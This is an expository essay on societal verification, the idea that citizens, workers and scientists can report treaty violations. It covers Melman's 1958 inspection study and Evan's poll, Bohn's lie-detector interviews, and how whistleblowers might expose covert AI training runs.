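# Societal verification: citizens and scientists as inspectors of arms and AI agreements

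## What societal verification is and what it needs in order to work

Societal verification is the monitoring of a treaty by the wider community, in addition to technical means and official inspectors. It relies on a state's own citizens, workers and scientists to report violations. A government that breaks an arms agreement can put a factory underground or move equipment before inspectors arrive, but it cannot hide the factory from the people who design, staff and supply it. In the late 1950s Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, and the arms control researcher Lewis Bohn separately proposed that such people should report to an international body, which Melman called "inspection by the people". Kirk Bansak (2012) recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the idea went out of fashion later in the 1960s, when the Cold War intensified and attention shifted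 to reconnaissance satellites. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived it for a world without nuclear weapons in *Societal Verification* (1993), and researchers who draft limits on artificial intelligence now include versions of it.

### How states check each other

Verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. This definition follows *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. Judging compliance matters as much as gathering the information. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, note that the same facts can lead to a public accusation or to a consultation that settles the matter, depending on the politics at the time.

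Most of the facts used in verification come from national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intelligence that a state uses to watch another state from outside. UNIDIR and VERTIC concede that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything an intelligence service can find out. On-site inspection means visits by foreign or international inspectors to places inside a state, whether on a schedule, at short notice or after an accusation. Some treaties also set up a permanent inspectorate, an international body that investigates on behalf of all the parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under societal verification, the inspectorate would also receive reports from the public.

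These methods leave gaps. Barry Portnoy located them in *Arms Control Procedure* (1971) by following a weapon from research and development through testing and production to deployment. Seismic stations detect tests, and satellites photograph missiles in the field. But research and production happen indoors, and no inspectorate could search every building in a large country that might hold a laboratory or an assembly line. Satellites sometimes miss details of deployment too, such as how many warheads a missile carries. Portnoy was writing during the US–Soviet talks on strategic arms, when the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads each and the Soviet Union was testing them. An inspector would have to come within a few feet to count the warheads, which neither government was likely to allow, but the crews who fit them know the number.

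Societal verification is meant to obtain knowledge of this kind, which exists "in the minds of human beings", a phrase Bansak quotes from the early literature. A large violation involves many people, and Melman argued that a leak from any one of them would be enough to frustrate the use of a secret stockpile. Suppose that each of 5,000 people in a project has one chance in a thousand of reporting it, and that each decides independently. The probability of at least one report is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. With 1,000 people it is 63 percent, and with 20 people it is 2 percent. But people in a secret project do not decide independently. The same security office selects them, they face the same legal penalties, and they may share a belief that their country needs the weapon. If whatever keeps one of them silent also keeps the others silent, involving more people raises the probability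 of a report much less than the formula suggests.

### Three practices under one name

Citizen reporting means telling an international body about a violation in one's own country. Anyone can do it, but an ordinary resident usually has only fragments to offer, such as guarded trucks at night or a new power line to an unmarked building. Insiders, whom much of the literature calls whistleblowers, are people who work on a project, supply it or oversee it. They may know what the project is for and can sometimes bring documents. They also have more to lose, and some go to a newspaper or a foreign government instead of an inspectorate.

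Open-source monitoring needs neither group because it is done by outsiders, often in another country, who piece together public material such as commercial satellite images, trade records and job advertisements. They run little risk, but they can find only information about the project that has become public.

Authors use the term "societal verification" for different activities. Rotblat meant any monitoring that involves the whole community or broad groups of it, as opposed to specialist teams with instruments, and he treated reports from the general public separately from whistle-blowing by scientists and technologists. Two decades later, *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, applied the term to governments and international organisations using information that individuals and expert communities produce, without asking citizens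 to become whistleblowers or amateur spies. This definition excludes the practice at the centre of Rotblat's scheme. Gastelum, in *Societal Verification for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, also defines the term by the use of data from the public. She distinguishes observation, which collects what people already publish for other reasons, from mobilisation, which asks them to produce something new. Bansak gives an example of mobilisation in which an app turns phones into seismic detectors, so that a whole population could help to monitor a ban on nuclear tests.

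The AI literature draws the boundaries of societal verification differently again. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes whistleblowers as national technical means, because a state can encourage them without the consent of the state it suspects. This fits an insider who talks to a foreign government, which the insider's own state will probably treat as espionage, but it fits poorly when the insider reports to an inspectorate under a treaty that state has signed. Each practice also needs its own evidence that it works. An analyst abroad who finds a missile silo in a satellite picture has risked very little, so the discovery is no reason to expect that an engineer at the silo would risk prison to report it.

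### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy reviewed the early proposals and concluded that popular reporting can succeed only if enough people are willing to report, they have a safe channel to the inspectorate, they know of the violation and recognise it as one, and the inspectorate can tell true reports from false ones. We can use these four conditions to judge the historical cases and then the proposals for AI.

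He expected willingness to be the hardest to secure. Earlier authors had suggested rewards and a right to resettle abroad, but he could not see how an inspectorate would deliver the money or get the informant across the border if a hostile government tried to stop it. He also expected little from laws that make silence a crime, because a person whose government wants secrecy while its laws demand disclosure will most likely do nothing. He thought persuasion was more promising. People would report if they believed that the agreement served their country and their own survival, so governments would have to make the case for it to their public.

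The reporting channel has to work even if a government wants to close it. Proposals ranged from telephone offices for anonymous calls to a radio transmitter in every household. Portnoy preferred the ordinary post because the parties could test it by checking whether letters arrived. That is a good test of the channel, but the post gives weaker protection to the person who uses it. The police may still work out who wrote a letter that arrives safely, especially if only a dozen people knew the information in it.

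A stricter arms limit leaves fewer potential witnesses to a serious violation, because a smaller violation is enough to matter. Portnoy considered a freeze that left the United States and the Soviet Union with over 1,000 launchers each on land and over 500 under water. A government would need so many extra weapons to tip that balance that many thousands of its citizens would know about the scheme. Under a ban on all nuclear arms, a small group of scientists and politicians could commit a serious violation with three or four warheads that fit into suitcases.

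Workers may also fail to recognize forbidden work. The V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, had over 80,000 parts, so thousands of people helped make it, but a worker who machines a valve may not know what it is for. Governments can make such ignorance more common through compartmentation, which means dividing secret work so that each person knows only the part they need. Portnoy thought the inspectorate could respond by describing, in technical journals and public statements, the machines, processes and dimensions that point to forbidden work.

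False reports are another problem. Some come from honest people who are mistaken, and others may come from a government that wants to overwhelm the inspectorate while cheating. Ambiguous reports could also cause repeated international crises until the parties abandoned the agreement. Portnoy compared this with the European Commission on Human Rights, which took complaints from individuals against states. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and had rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government for comments. An arms inspectorate might have to screen reports as strictly, and faster. Anonymity protects people who report but makes vetting harder, because the inspectorate cannot question someone it cannot identify. Rotblat thought it should disregard anonymous reports altogether.

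Despite these problems, Portnoy advised states to use inspection by the people, at first to supplement conventional methods, and to rely on it more only as they gained confidence in how it handled reports.

### Training runs and compute

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers set these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. A single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 800 years to do that much. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about a month, which is why developers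 train large models in data centres full of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and notes that leading projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands.

Progress in AI depends on algorithms, data, chips and data centres, but only the chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Many proposed agreements therefore limit compute, for instance by capping the FLOP in one training run or the size of a data centre. A covert training run is one that exceeds the agreed limit and that a party hides from the others. It might take place in a known data centre under a false description, or in an undeclared one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty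 Verification?* (2026) considers whether a data centre could be hidden on the sea floor. Small projects are far easier to hide. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Large runs are easier to detect because they need buildings, electricity and staff. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, six would use satellites to search for hidden capacity and five would protect whistleblowers.

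### Detecting a violation and deterring one

Detecting a violation means finding one that has happened or is under way, and the timing matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the standard the United States has used, under which a treaty is effectively verifiable if the government is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard is hard to meet for a training run that lasts a few months. An engineer may need weeks to understand what the run is for and decide to report it. The inspectorate must then vet the report and gain access before the run ends, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and move.

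Deterrence works on a government that is still deciding whether to cheat. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that it does not require certain detection, since a would-be violator can never be sure of going unnoticed, or for how long. Portnoy thought deterrence might be the most important effect of inspection by the people. A public campaign for reporting would make officials less sure of their own staff and of their government's real policy. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on whistleblowers for both detection and deterrence. But a government that fears its staff can employ fewer people and tell each of them less. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers. Such a project may escape exposure, though it would probably be slower and have less talent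 to draw on.

Deterrence is much harder to observe than detection, because a violation that a government considered and then dropped may leave no record, while a report that leads to an investigation usually does. If an inspectorate receives no reports, the country may be complying fully, or its people may be too frightened to report. The historical cases are therefore mainly evidence about detection. The two are connected, though, because a government that has seen insiders elsewhere keep silent has less reason to fear that its own will report it.

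Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that they are likely to be critical if states need verification in the near future. It is unclear whether they could expose a covert training run early enough for the other parties to act if a state is determined to hide it.

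## The Columbia University study of 1958 and its six-nation poll

Melman turned to ordinary people because his study of inspection had identified kinds of violations that nobody could reliably detect by examining objects. The study began at Columbia University in January 1957 and examined whether an international inspectorate could enforce a ban on producing any major weapon. Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) combines his general report with papers by engineers, scientists and social scientists. The papers use only public information and take the United States as the country under inspection. Melman called a system workable if it made evasion extremely difficult, since he thought no system could guarantee perfect compliance.

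### What inspectors could miss

Some military activity was easy to monitor. The physicist Jay Orear concluded that stations within 300 miles of a blast would detect any nuclear test appreciably larger than the biggest conventional bombs of the Second World War. D. G. Brennan similarly concluded that radar would detect the launch of long-range missiles. Inspectors could also watch the factories that made precision gyroscopes, which missiles use to track their orientation. Some gyroscope parts had to be accurate to millionths of an inch, and few plants had the machines for such work.

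Other parts of a missile were much less useful to inspectors. A builder could buy components for electronic guidance in a well-stocked radio shop, and most rocket fuels came from common industrial chemicals. Aerial photographs would show a large missile factory but would be nearly useless for finding missiles in camouflaged underground sites. Walter Levison, who wrote the paper on aerial inspection, compared identifying such sites to picking out manhole covers from 50,000 feet.

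The most serious gap concerned weapons a country already owned. Each government would declare its stockpile when the agreement began, and the inspectorate would have to check that the declaration was complete. Military records would help, but a government could forge them. Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein therefore tried to estimate a factory's past output from what it had consumed. They worked at a plant in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. Their method was to measure how output depended on physical inputs during a trial period, then apply the same equation to old records of inputs such as water or electricity. They found that the error could well be too large for checking a stockpile. The plant had become more productive over the years, so the relation between inputs and output had changed. The method would also fail if a plant had always diverted the same share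 of its products, because the diversion would look like part of its normal operation.

Nuclear material raised a similar difficulty. Processing plants could measure the uranium entering and leaving only to within a few percent, and a few percent of many years' production could be enough for a dangerous number of warheads. Melman concluded that checking a declared stockpile by accounting for materials was still a largely unsolved problem.

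Disguised production was the other large gap. Melman relied on two historical cases, Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War and the workshops of the Haganah, the underground Jewish army in Palestine under British rule. The British searched roads, ports and airports, and went from house to house under curfew, but found no more than one percent of the weapons that the Haganah made or smuggled in. Some of its workshops employed over a hundred people. One arms operation was inside a leather tannery, where the smell kept British officers from entering. Former members told Melman that the Haganah's leaders knew of no proven British agent in their ranks. The one percent figure appears to come from the Haganah's side, and the weapons made locally were no larger than three-inch mortars, which are much easier to hide than missiles. Even so, the British were a capable force with far wider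 powers than an inspectorate would have, and they found almost nothing.

Melman thought that secret production had succeeded in both countries because a government, or in Palestine a shadow government, protected committed organisers, and much of the population sympathised with them. He concluded that under those conditions a state could evade controls on materials, machines and finished products with considerable success, as long as inspectors learned nothing from the people who did the work. He therefore proposed getting the information from those people. The Palestinian case supports this proposal but also raises a doubt about it, because many people knew about the workshops and almost none of them told the British.

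### The manpower argument

Melman estimated the labour a serious violation would take, to show that it would have many witnesses. He assumed that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the largest countries, even if only about half reached their targets. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to build in quantity, and an hour of labour cost about $5 with overheads. Each missile would therefore take 400,000 man-hours, or 200 man-years at 2,000 hours a year, and the whole force would take between 40,000 and 80,000 man-years. Melman expected a secret programme to last about two years, which implies 20,000 to 40,000 people working full time. The estimate leaves out research, new factories and the warheads.

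Melman used these numbers to argue that a single leak would be enough. The informant would not need to describe the whole programme, because the inspectorate could follow up the report with its own searches. Melman also thought the inspectors had an advantage. A large missile has 20,000 to 30,000 parts, so a government would have to conceal the work at many points at once, while the inspectorate needed to discover it at only a few.

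However, the calculation counts the labour of many people who would not be witnesses. It converts the entire price of a missile into man-hours, so it includes the miner who dug the ore and the operator of the power station, neither of whom would know anything about a missile. Melman pointed out that compartmentation was common in American companies, where it would not look suspicious, and that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had used it on a very large scale. He therefore wanted every government to give the inspectorate a list of all the places where it kept work confidential, whatever the reason.

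It is harder to keep the people who assemble, move and install a missile from knowing what it is. Even the Redstone, a United States Army missile much smaller than an intercontinental one, was 63 feet long. Melman's argument is strongest for these workers, but his figures do not show how many there would be.

### How a report would reach the inspectorate

Melman wanted the disarmament agreement to explicitly require citizens of every participating country to report violations to the inspectorate. The agreement would also reserve a minimum amount of radio and television time and newspaper space for the inspectorate to reach the public, and its staff would take part in the work of local universities. Their main message would be that the agreement protected humanity from extermination and that breaking it was a crime against humanity. Melman hoped that people who accepted this would feel a loyalty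 that appeals to national loyalty could not override.

The inspectorate would also publish the signs of forbidden work, a step Portnoy also later advised. Melman's list of these signs included some that people outside the arms industry might notice, such as a university workshop making military components, a disguised research laboratory, or certain kinds of accident.

Someone who saw such a sign could write to a publicly announced address in the capital. Melman first proposed the testable postal channel that Portnoy later recommended. Inspectors would post a constant stream of trial letters and packages from all over the country, and treat missing or opened mail as evidence of a secret effort against them. Because a skilled censor can open an envelope and reseal it, Melman proposed using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design trial mail that would show tampering. But a government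 knows who works on its secret project and could open only the letters those people send, so almost all the trial letters would arrive untouched.

The inspectorate would automatically protect anyone who reported secret production. Melman mentioned temporary local security and help moving to another country, and he thought courts outside the national system might have to try violations. He left the details to lawyers and did not address the problem, later raised by Portnoy, that a hostile government could stop an informant from leaving.

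Once a report arrived, inspectors would investigate it with unrestricted access to places and people. Melman intended public reporting to work alongside a large professional staff. He estimated the field staff needed for twelve kinds of inspection in the United States, from aerial photography to checks at explosives plants, and his figures total about 15,000 to 31,000 people. Even a staff of that size would mostly watch places already known to make aircraft, explosives, electronics or nuclear material, but public reports could lead it to places nobody had thought to watch.

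### The evasion teams

Melman also asked three teams of technically trained people to find ways to evade his inspection system. The teams received the same instructions, worked independently and included no soldiers or government officials. Team A studied secret production, Team B studied what a country could prepare before inspection began, and Team C played a second-rank power.

The teams thought it would be very difficult to produce complex weapons in secret, even with ingenious methods. Team B judged that a government would be most likely to succeed if it hid weapons while the agreement was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. Team B proposed placing missiles at fixed underwater sites and described systems that as few as six men could operate. Melman warned that the reports might dismay readers, but noted that the main technologies in them were already public and that full-time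 military planners had probably devised better schemes.

Team B's plan is a serious problem for the manpower argument. Building a missile force may take tens of thousands of people, but a government that hides part of an existing force has already done that work legally. Only the people who move, guard and operate the hidden missiles take part in the violation. Melman thought this would still involve many people, but he did not estimate how many, as he had for production. The original workers could help if they remembered how many missiles had left the factory and noticed that the declared total was too low. However, most of them would know only about their own plant, and the official total might combine the output of many plants. Inspection by the people was therefore least certain to detect hidden stocks of existing weapons, which Melman considered the most dangerous gap. He suggested that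 early agreements might have to control new production while allowing governments to keep registered stores of old weapons.

He also answered that six men could fire a weapon but not conduct a military campaign, which would need the support of at least part of the population. He therefore gave much weight to what he called an "evasion mentality". People with this mentality hold an ideology that requires them to evade disarmament, and they regard making and using weapons of mass destruction as reasonable or even praiseworthy. Melman thought the final defence against cheating was a society in which most people found such acts unthinkable. Early agreements, even partial ones, would help create it by reducing the fear that leads countries to arm in secret. He also passed on a suggestion that an international agency should monitor political discussion in each country for signs of an evasion mentality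 and alert the inspectorate.

The value of public reporting therefore depends on who is cheating. If most of a country believes that it must rearm, few people will report it. If most people oppose rearmament, they may report it, but the government also has less reason to try. Public reporting is most useful when a small group rearms against the wishes of the public. Melman described such a case near the start of his report. Some senior officers believe that the politicians who signed the agreement have exposed the country to attack, and they organise secret production, perhaps with the private approval of officials. They would need to recruit thousands of workers who might not share their opinion.

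### Evan's poll

The scheme required people to be willing to report, and William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, organised a poll to find out whether they were. In March 1958 interviewers from George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates questioned people in person in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and India. The newspaper *Yomiuri* conducted the poll in Japan. Altogether 3,629 people took part.

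Evan first asked respondents whether they favoured a world-wide organisation that would use regular inspections to make sure no nation, "including Russia and the United States", made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. He then asked whether, if this organisation existed, it should be each person's duty to report any secret attempt to make them. Third, he asked whether respondents would themselves report to the organisation's office in their country if they knew that "someone in (name of country) was attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons".

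| Country | Sample | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report personally | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

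Evan had expected support to fall from each question to the next. People could approve of inspection without doing anything, but a duty to report could set them against a friend, a neighbour or the government, and answering yes to the third question meant accepting that conflict themselves. Support fell as he expected in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but it rose in the United States, where more people promised to report to the inspectorate than wanted it to exist. Comments that Americans volunteered help explain the rise. Opponents of the inspectorate often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while people who promised to report tended to say that citizens should obey the law.

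The samples were uneven in quality. The Indian interviewers covered only two states and Delhi, and they drew names from electoral registers that listed few women, so the sample contained 61 women and 189 men. In Japan 43 percent of the respondents were college graduates, and more than half of the 47 manual workers were fishermen, who may have been unusually worried about fallout from nuclear tests. The American and British samples were much larger and fairly representative by age and sex. They produced the highest and lowest figures among the Western countries for personal willingness to report, so a large sample alone does not explain a high or low result.

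Scientists and engineers mattered most to Melman because they would be needed to build a missile and could recognise forbidden work. Of the 51 scientists and engineers in the poll, 84 percent said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of the other 3,578 respondents. Sixty-seven percent answered yes to all three questions, compared with 55 percent of the others. Evan suggested that they understood the weapons better and that science had accustomed them to cooperating across borders.

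The 84 percent represents only about 43 of 51 scientists, and Evan did not report which countries they came from. Among all respondents, 80 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Japanese said that they would report, against 50 percent of the British. If most of the scientists lived in the United States or Japan, nationality could explain nearly all of the difference between them and other respondents. The result is encouraging for Melman's scheme, but it is weak evidence that scientists were more willing to report than their compatriots.

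### What the answers meant

To test whether the questions measured loyalty to humanity above the nation, Evan put them to two groups in New York City that he expected to disagree. The Federation of American Scientists had campaigned for over ten years for international control of atomic weapons, while the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, stressed patriotism and military strength. Among 32 members of the Federation, 97 percent favoured inspection and 84 percent would report a violation. Among 76 Legionnaires, the figures were 53 and 59 percent.

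The groups differed as Evan had expected, but the Legionnaires' answers were surprising. A majority of this strongly patriotic group promised to report to a world organisation, and more of them would report to it than favoured creating it. Evan concluded that respondents did not necessarily see the question as a choice between their nation and humanity. Since the situation was unfamiliar, they may have fallen back on general ideas about peace or obeying the law.

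Respondents may also have pictured a criminal or a foreign agent. Portnoy criticised the word "someone" in the third question because nobody can tell how many respondents took it to include their own government, or a person acting with its authority. This is a serious flaw, because Melman considered evasion by a government, or part of one, more serious than evasion by an outside group. A citizen who reports a private bomb-maker helps the state enforce its law, but the police may consider it a crime to report a state factory. The Legionnaires' answers and the American comments about obeying the law fit the case of the private bomb-maker much better.

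The wording also removed most practical obstacles to reporting. Respondents had to imagine that they already knew of the violation, knew that the weapons were forbidden, and had an office in their own country to which they could report. The question did not mention prison or the loss of a job. An answer of yes therefore shows that a person approved of reporting when it appeared to require no sacrifice. Another survey in the same volume suggests how much willingness can depend on the sacrifice required. Melman asked members of the Columbia faculty about working for an international inspectorate, a job that involved no danger. Of those who replied, 68 percent would consider a two-year appointment, but only 16 percent would be prepared to join permanently.

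Evan accepted that the answers might not predict behaviour. People act most reliably on opinions they hold strongly, and few respondents could have had a strong opinion about a duty they had just heard of. He still saw two reasons for optimism. The answers seemed to express a lasting commitment to peace, and an agreement would have the force of law, which often makes the public view a requirement more favourably. He expected support to grow after the agreement came into force, "barring government efforts to undermine the agreement". His second reason is therefore weakest in the most important case, that of a government secretly rearming, because such a government would be making those efforts.

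Melman replied that even if only half of the people who favoured the scheme acted on their opinion, they would still be a massive obstacle to secret rearmament. On the third question, half would mean 40 percent of Americans and 25 percent of the British. These proportions would be large enough if a secret project employed a random sample of the public. But a government would choose people it expected to stay silent, and a national poll cannot show how many of them would report the project. The poll is more informative about the neighbours, suppliers and junior workers whom the government cannot select so carefully.

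Evan also found that in every country, people who worried more about a nuclear world war were more willing to report violations. He expected support for inspection by the people to increase if the fear of war increased, unless governments offered military alliances as another source of safety. But the same fear could help a government justify secret weapons. A person who is afraid of war may want the inspectorate to stop all rearmament, or may want their own country to rearm first, and Evan did not ask which they wanted.

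The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung carried out a similar survey in Norway in 1964 and later included the study in *Essays in Peace Research*. According to Portnoy, an overwhelming majority of Norwegians favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part. Evan's result was therefore not limited to his six countries or to one month in 1958. But Norway, like those countries, was a democracy outside the communist bloc, and both surveys asked about an inspectorate that did not exist.

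### A hostile population and the Soviet Union

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool raised a more basic objection in his essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), where he discussed Bohn's parallel idea of "psychological inspection". RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes this as looking for violations in people instead of places. Pool argued that no inspection scheme is likely to succeed if the population is united against the inspectors and determined to protect its government. He compared this with guerrilla warfare, in which even a small band can survive if the local people will hide it. The Haganah's success against the British fits his argument closely.

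An inspectorate might meet less hostility than the British did. In both of Melman's historical cases, people were evading restrictions that foreign powers had imposed. Portnoy quotes a 1968 study by R. D. Burns of arms agreements between the world wars, which found frequent violations of imposed treaties and relatively few of negotiated ones. A population may be more willing to help inspectors whom its own government has invited. That willingness could disappear, though, if the government later told its people that the other side was cheating.

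This danger looks larger in Pool's account of public opinion than in Evan's poll. Pool thought that on subjects outside their own experience, people reason from familiar situations and follow the example of leaders they respect. No national leader had yet told Evan's respondents what a loyal citizen should do about an inspectorate, and their answers could change quickly once one did.

Pool saw this as a reason to make leaders commit themselves in public. If Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regularly told his people that they had a duty to help the inspectors, a secret programme would become harder to run. Some technicians and party officials would take the speeches seriously, and the programme's organisers could not be sure which ones. Pool admitted that this scenario was far-fetched under the conditions of 1960, but he thought that smaller public commitments would also make cheating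 riskier. In September of that year a scientist asked Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force. Khrushchev replied that he would sign such a proposal "at any time", according to a *New York Times* report that Portnoy quotes. The promise committed him to little, since nobody had offered him a treaty to sign.

Evan could not poll the Soviet Union or its allies because he had no access to their people. Melman doubted that a poll there would have been informative, because he thought Soviet citizens had very little freedom, at best, to express political opinions or criticise the government without fear of serious punishment. They had no independent trade unions, and the state had long trained them to keep information secret. A government that ruled by terror might also keep people silent about a weapons programme without an evasion mentality, even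 if most of them resented the programme. Melman concluded that if these conditions continued, inspection in the Soviet Union would have to depend almost entirely on the inspectorate. He hoped that its presence and repeated invitations to cooperate might gradually make people more willing to speak.

Portnoy was more hopeful. He saw no reason to assume that Soviet scientists would favour the idea less than Western ones, and he pointed to a Soviet tradition of ordinary citizens helping to enforce the law. He also cited an argument that an autocratic system would produce more informants than a free one because more people would want to act against it. But volunteers who helped the police enforce Soviet law had the state's approval, which anyone reporting the state to foreigners would lack. People who resented the state enough to report it might still have had no safe way to do so.

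The uncertainty about the Soviet Union raised doubts about whether the bargain was fair, as well as whether the method would work. Melman assumed that every party would accept the same inspection as the United States, but the same rules could produce many reports from one country and almost none from another. An American government that accepted his scheme would have had to expect it to expose more American secrets than Soviet ones.

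## Questioning the people who would know: Lewis Bohn's proposal and the lie detector

Melman's scheme depended on people coming forward, and would fail in a country where they were too frightened or too loyal to do so. Lewis Bohn had suggested a way around this problem in January 1956, a year before the Columbia study began, in a memorandum for RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Inspectors would choose people likely to know of a violation and question them, possibly with a lie detector. This was the "psychological inspection" that Pool discussed, and Bohn also called it "knowledge detection". He supported citizen reporting as well.

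### Choosing whom to ask

In a study of lie detectors for the US Department of Defense, the psychologist Jesse Orlansky described how the idea would work. He finished the study in 1962, and the department released a censored version two years later (Orlansky 1964, *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability*). The treaty would give inspectors access to scientists, military officers and political figures who would know through their jobs about troop movements, new weapons or nuclear tests. Inspectors would question some of these people regularly, probably choosing them at random. If the answers suggested a violation, the inspectors would ask to visit a particular place.

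Portnoy expected willingness to report to be the hardest condition to meet. This procedure largely removes that condition, and the interview provides a channel to the inspectorate. But the inspectors need a list that includes people who know of the violation, and a way to tell when those people are lying.

Orlansky thought the idea might help break a diplomatic deadlock. The United States wanted more on-site inspection than the Soviet Union would accept, and interviews could allow fewer visits without reducing confidence in the agreement. Interviewers could also ask about plans and intentions, which leave little physical evidence, and about new weapons that existing sensors could not detect. In *Inspection Techniques of Arms Control* (1960), the physicist Bernard Feld wanted researchers to study such methods as a way to find secret weapons research and hidden stockpiles. Few outsiders would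 notice the six men at one of Team B's underwater missile sites, but some senior officers would have to know where the missiles were.

Drawing up the list would be difficult. Feld pointed out that the inspectorate would first have to learn who the key people were in each field, and then which of them were likely to know about secret work. He suggested a census of specialists, which might show that a large group of scientists had disappeared from civilian research. The census would miss scientists who went straight from university into a secret laboratory, unless the inspectorate also had complete student records.

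A government would know who was on the list and could give the secret work to deputies and recent graduates who were not on it. Even questioning everyone on the list would then reveal nothing. Orlansky noted that leaders would not need to lie if their subordinates kept them ignorant. The government would have to do the secret work without its most experienced scientists, which might delay a difficult weapon by years but would matter much less for hiding missiles it already had.

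Ralph Gerard of the University of Michigan wanted to use the same technology on statesmen, a proposal he called "truth detection" in *To prevent another world war* (Gerard, 1961). Orlansky quotes its main provision, under which everyone who spoke officially for a country, in private negotiations or in public, would take a test given by technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations. A leader could also volunteer for a test to convince the world that a statement was true. This is harder than Bohn's task, because the result depends on one person and an error could mislead a whole government. A leader might also pass the test honestly and change his mind a month later, or sincerely repeat something false that his own generals had told him. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who came across the proposal in a book, wrote to Gerard in 1967 or later to ask about further work and whether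 the US arms control agency supported any.

### The evidence on lie detectors in 1962

A lie detector, or polygraph, records a person's breathing, blood pressure, pulse and the electrical resistance of their skin. People may react to a question because it embarrasses them or because the examiner is aggressive, so a reaction does not prove a lie. The examiner infers deception from reactions that recur only with one kind of question. Orlansky found that examiners did this largely by intuition and disagreed about which signals mattered most.

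US military and security agencies had carried out almost 200,000 polygraph examinations in ten years, but Orlansky could not find data showing how accurate they were. Officials told him that independent evidence had confirmed about 95 to 97 percent of their judgments, but they showed him no records. In published laboratory experiments, examiners were right in about 70 to 100 percent of cases, with a median of about 92 percent. Results from criminal investigations were harder to interpret because the examiner often knew of other evidence against the suspect, and the published reports did not make clear whether he had judged the case before or after a confession.

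The army's military police gave Orlansky some of the few detailed figures. Examiners saw signs of deception in 1,302 of 4,622 examinations. About 52 percent of those 1,302 led to admissions, and further investigation confirmed another 20 percent or so. Nobody could substantiate the remaining 27.5 percent. Only 117 of the 4,622 examinations concerned security, and the army did not report their results separately. Orlansky believed the polygraph worked, but he concluded that nobody knew how well.

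Joseph Kubis of Fordham University was then running government-funded experiments on the question. In the largest, which used a staged theft and 360 subjects, examiners correctly judged students guilty or innocent in 73 to 92 percent of cases. He also tested whether people could defeat the examination. Each subject picked a number, and the examiner tried to identify it from the polygraph record. Examiners succeeded in 75 to 80 percent of cases when subjects had no special instructions. One simple countermeasure made no difference, but two others reduced the examiners' success rate to between 10 and 25 percent. Subjects could also lead the examiner to a false number of their own choosing in 55 to 70 percent of cases.

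The countermeasure results were preliminary and came from only 20 subjects, and Orlansky was unsure whether an alert examiner would have noticed the trick. They still raise a serious concern for arms inspection, because the subjects had only brief instruction and a government could train its officials for months. Orlansky rated Soviet research on the relevant physiology as at least equal to American research. An official who could produce a false reaction might also send inspectors to an innocent site while his colleagues emptied the real one.

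Orlansky also doubted that the method would work on foreign officials who had no training. A polygraph examination works best when the examiner and the subject agree on right and wrong, and an official who misleads foreigners for his country's sake may feel no guilt. The examiner's identity can also affect the readings. In an experiment with 40 college students, skin responses were stronger when a Black examiner operated the instrument than when a white examiner did.

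The Soviet Union also showed no sign of agreeing to such tests. The deputy chairman of its Supreme Court had called methods such as lie detectors and brainwashing "loathesome to our legal ideals". American law was an obstacle too, because nobody could force a person to take a polygraph test. A treaty could treat refusal as suspicious, but innocent people might also refuse on principle.

### Polygraph research since Orlansky

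Orlansky recommended a research programme to settle how well lie detection worked. Four decades later, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that polygraph research had made little progress. The Council, part of the US National Academies, examined the use of polygraphs to screen employees at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people untrained in countermeasures. It also thought existing studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy in actual use.

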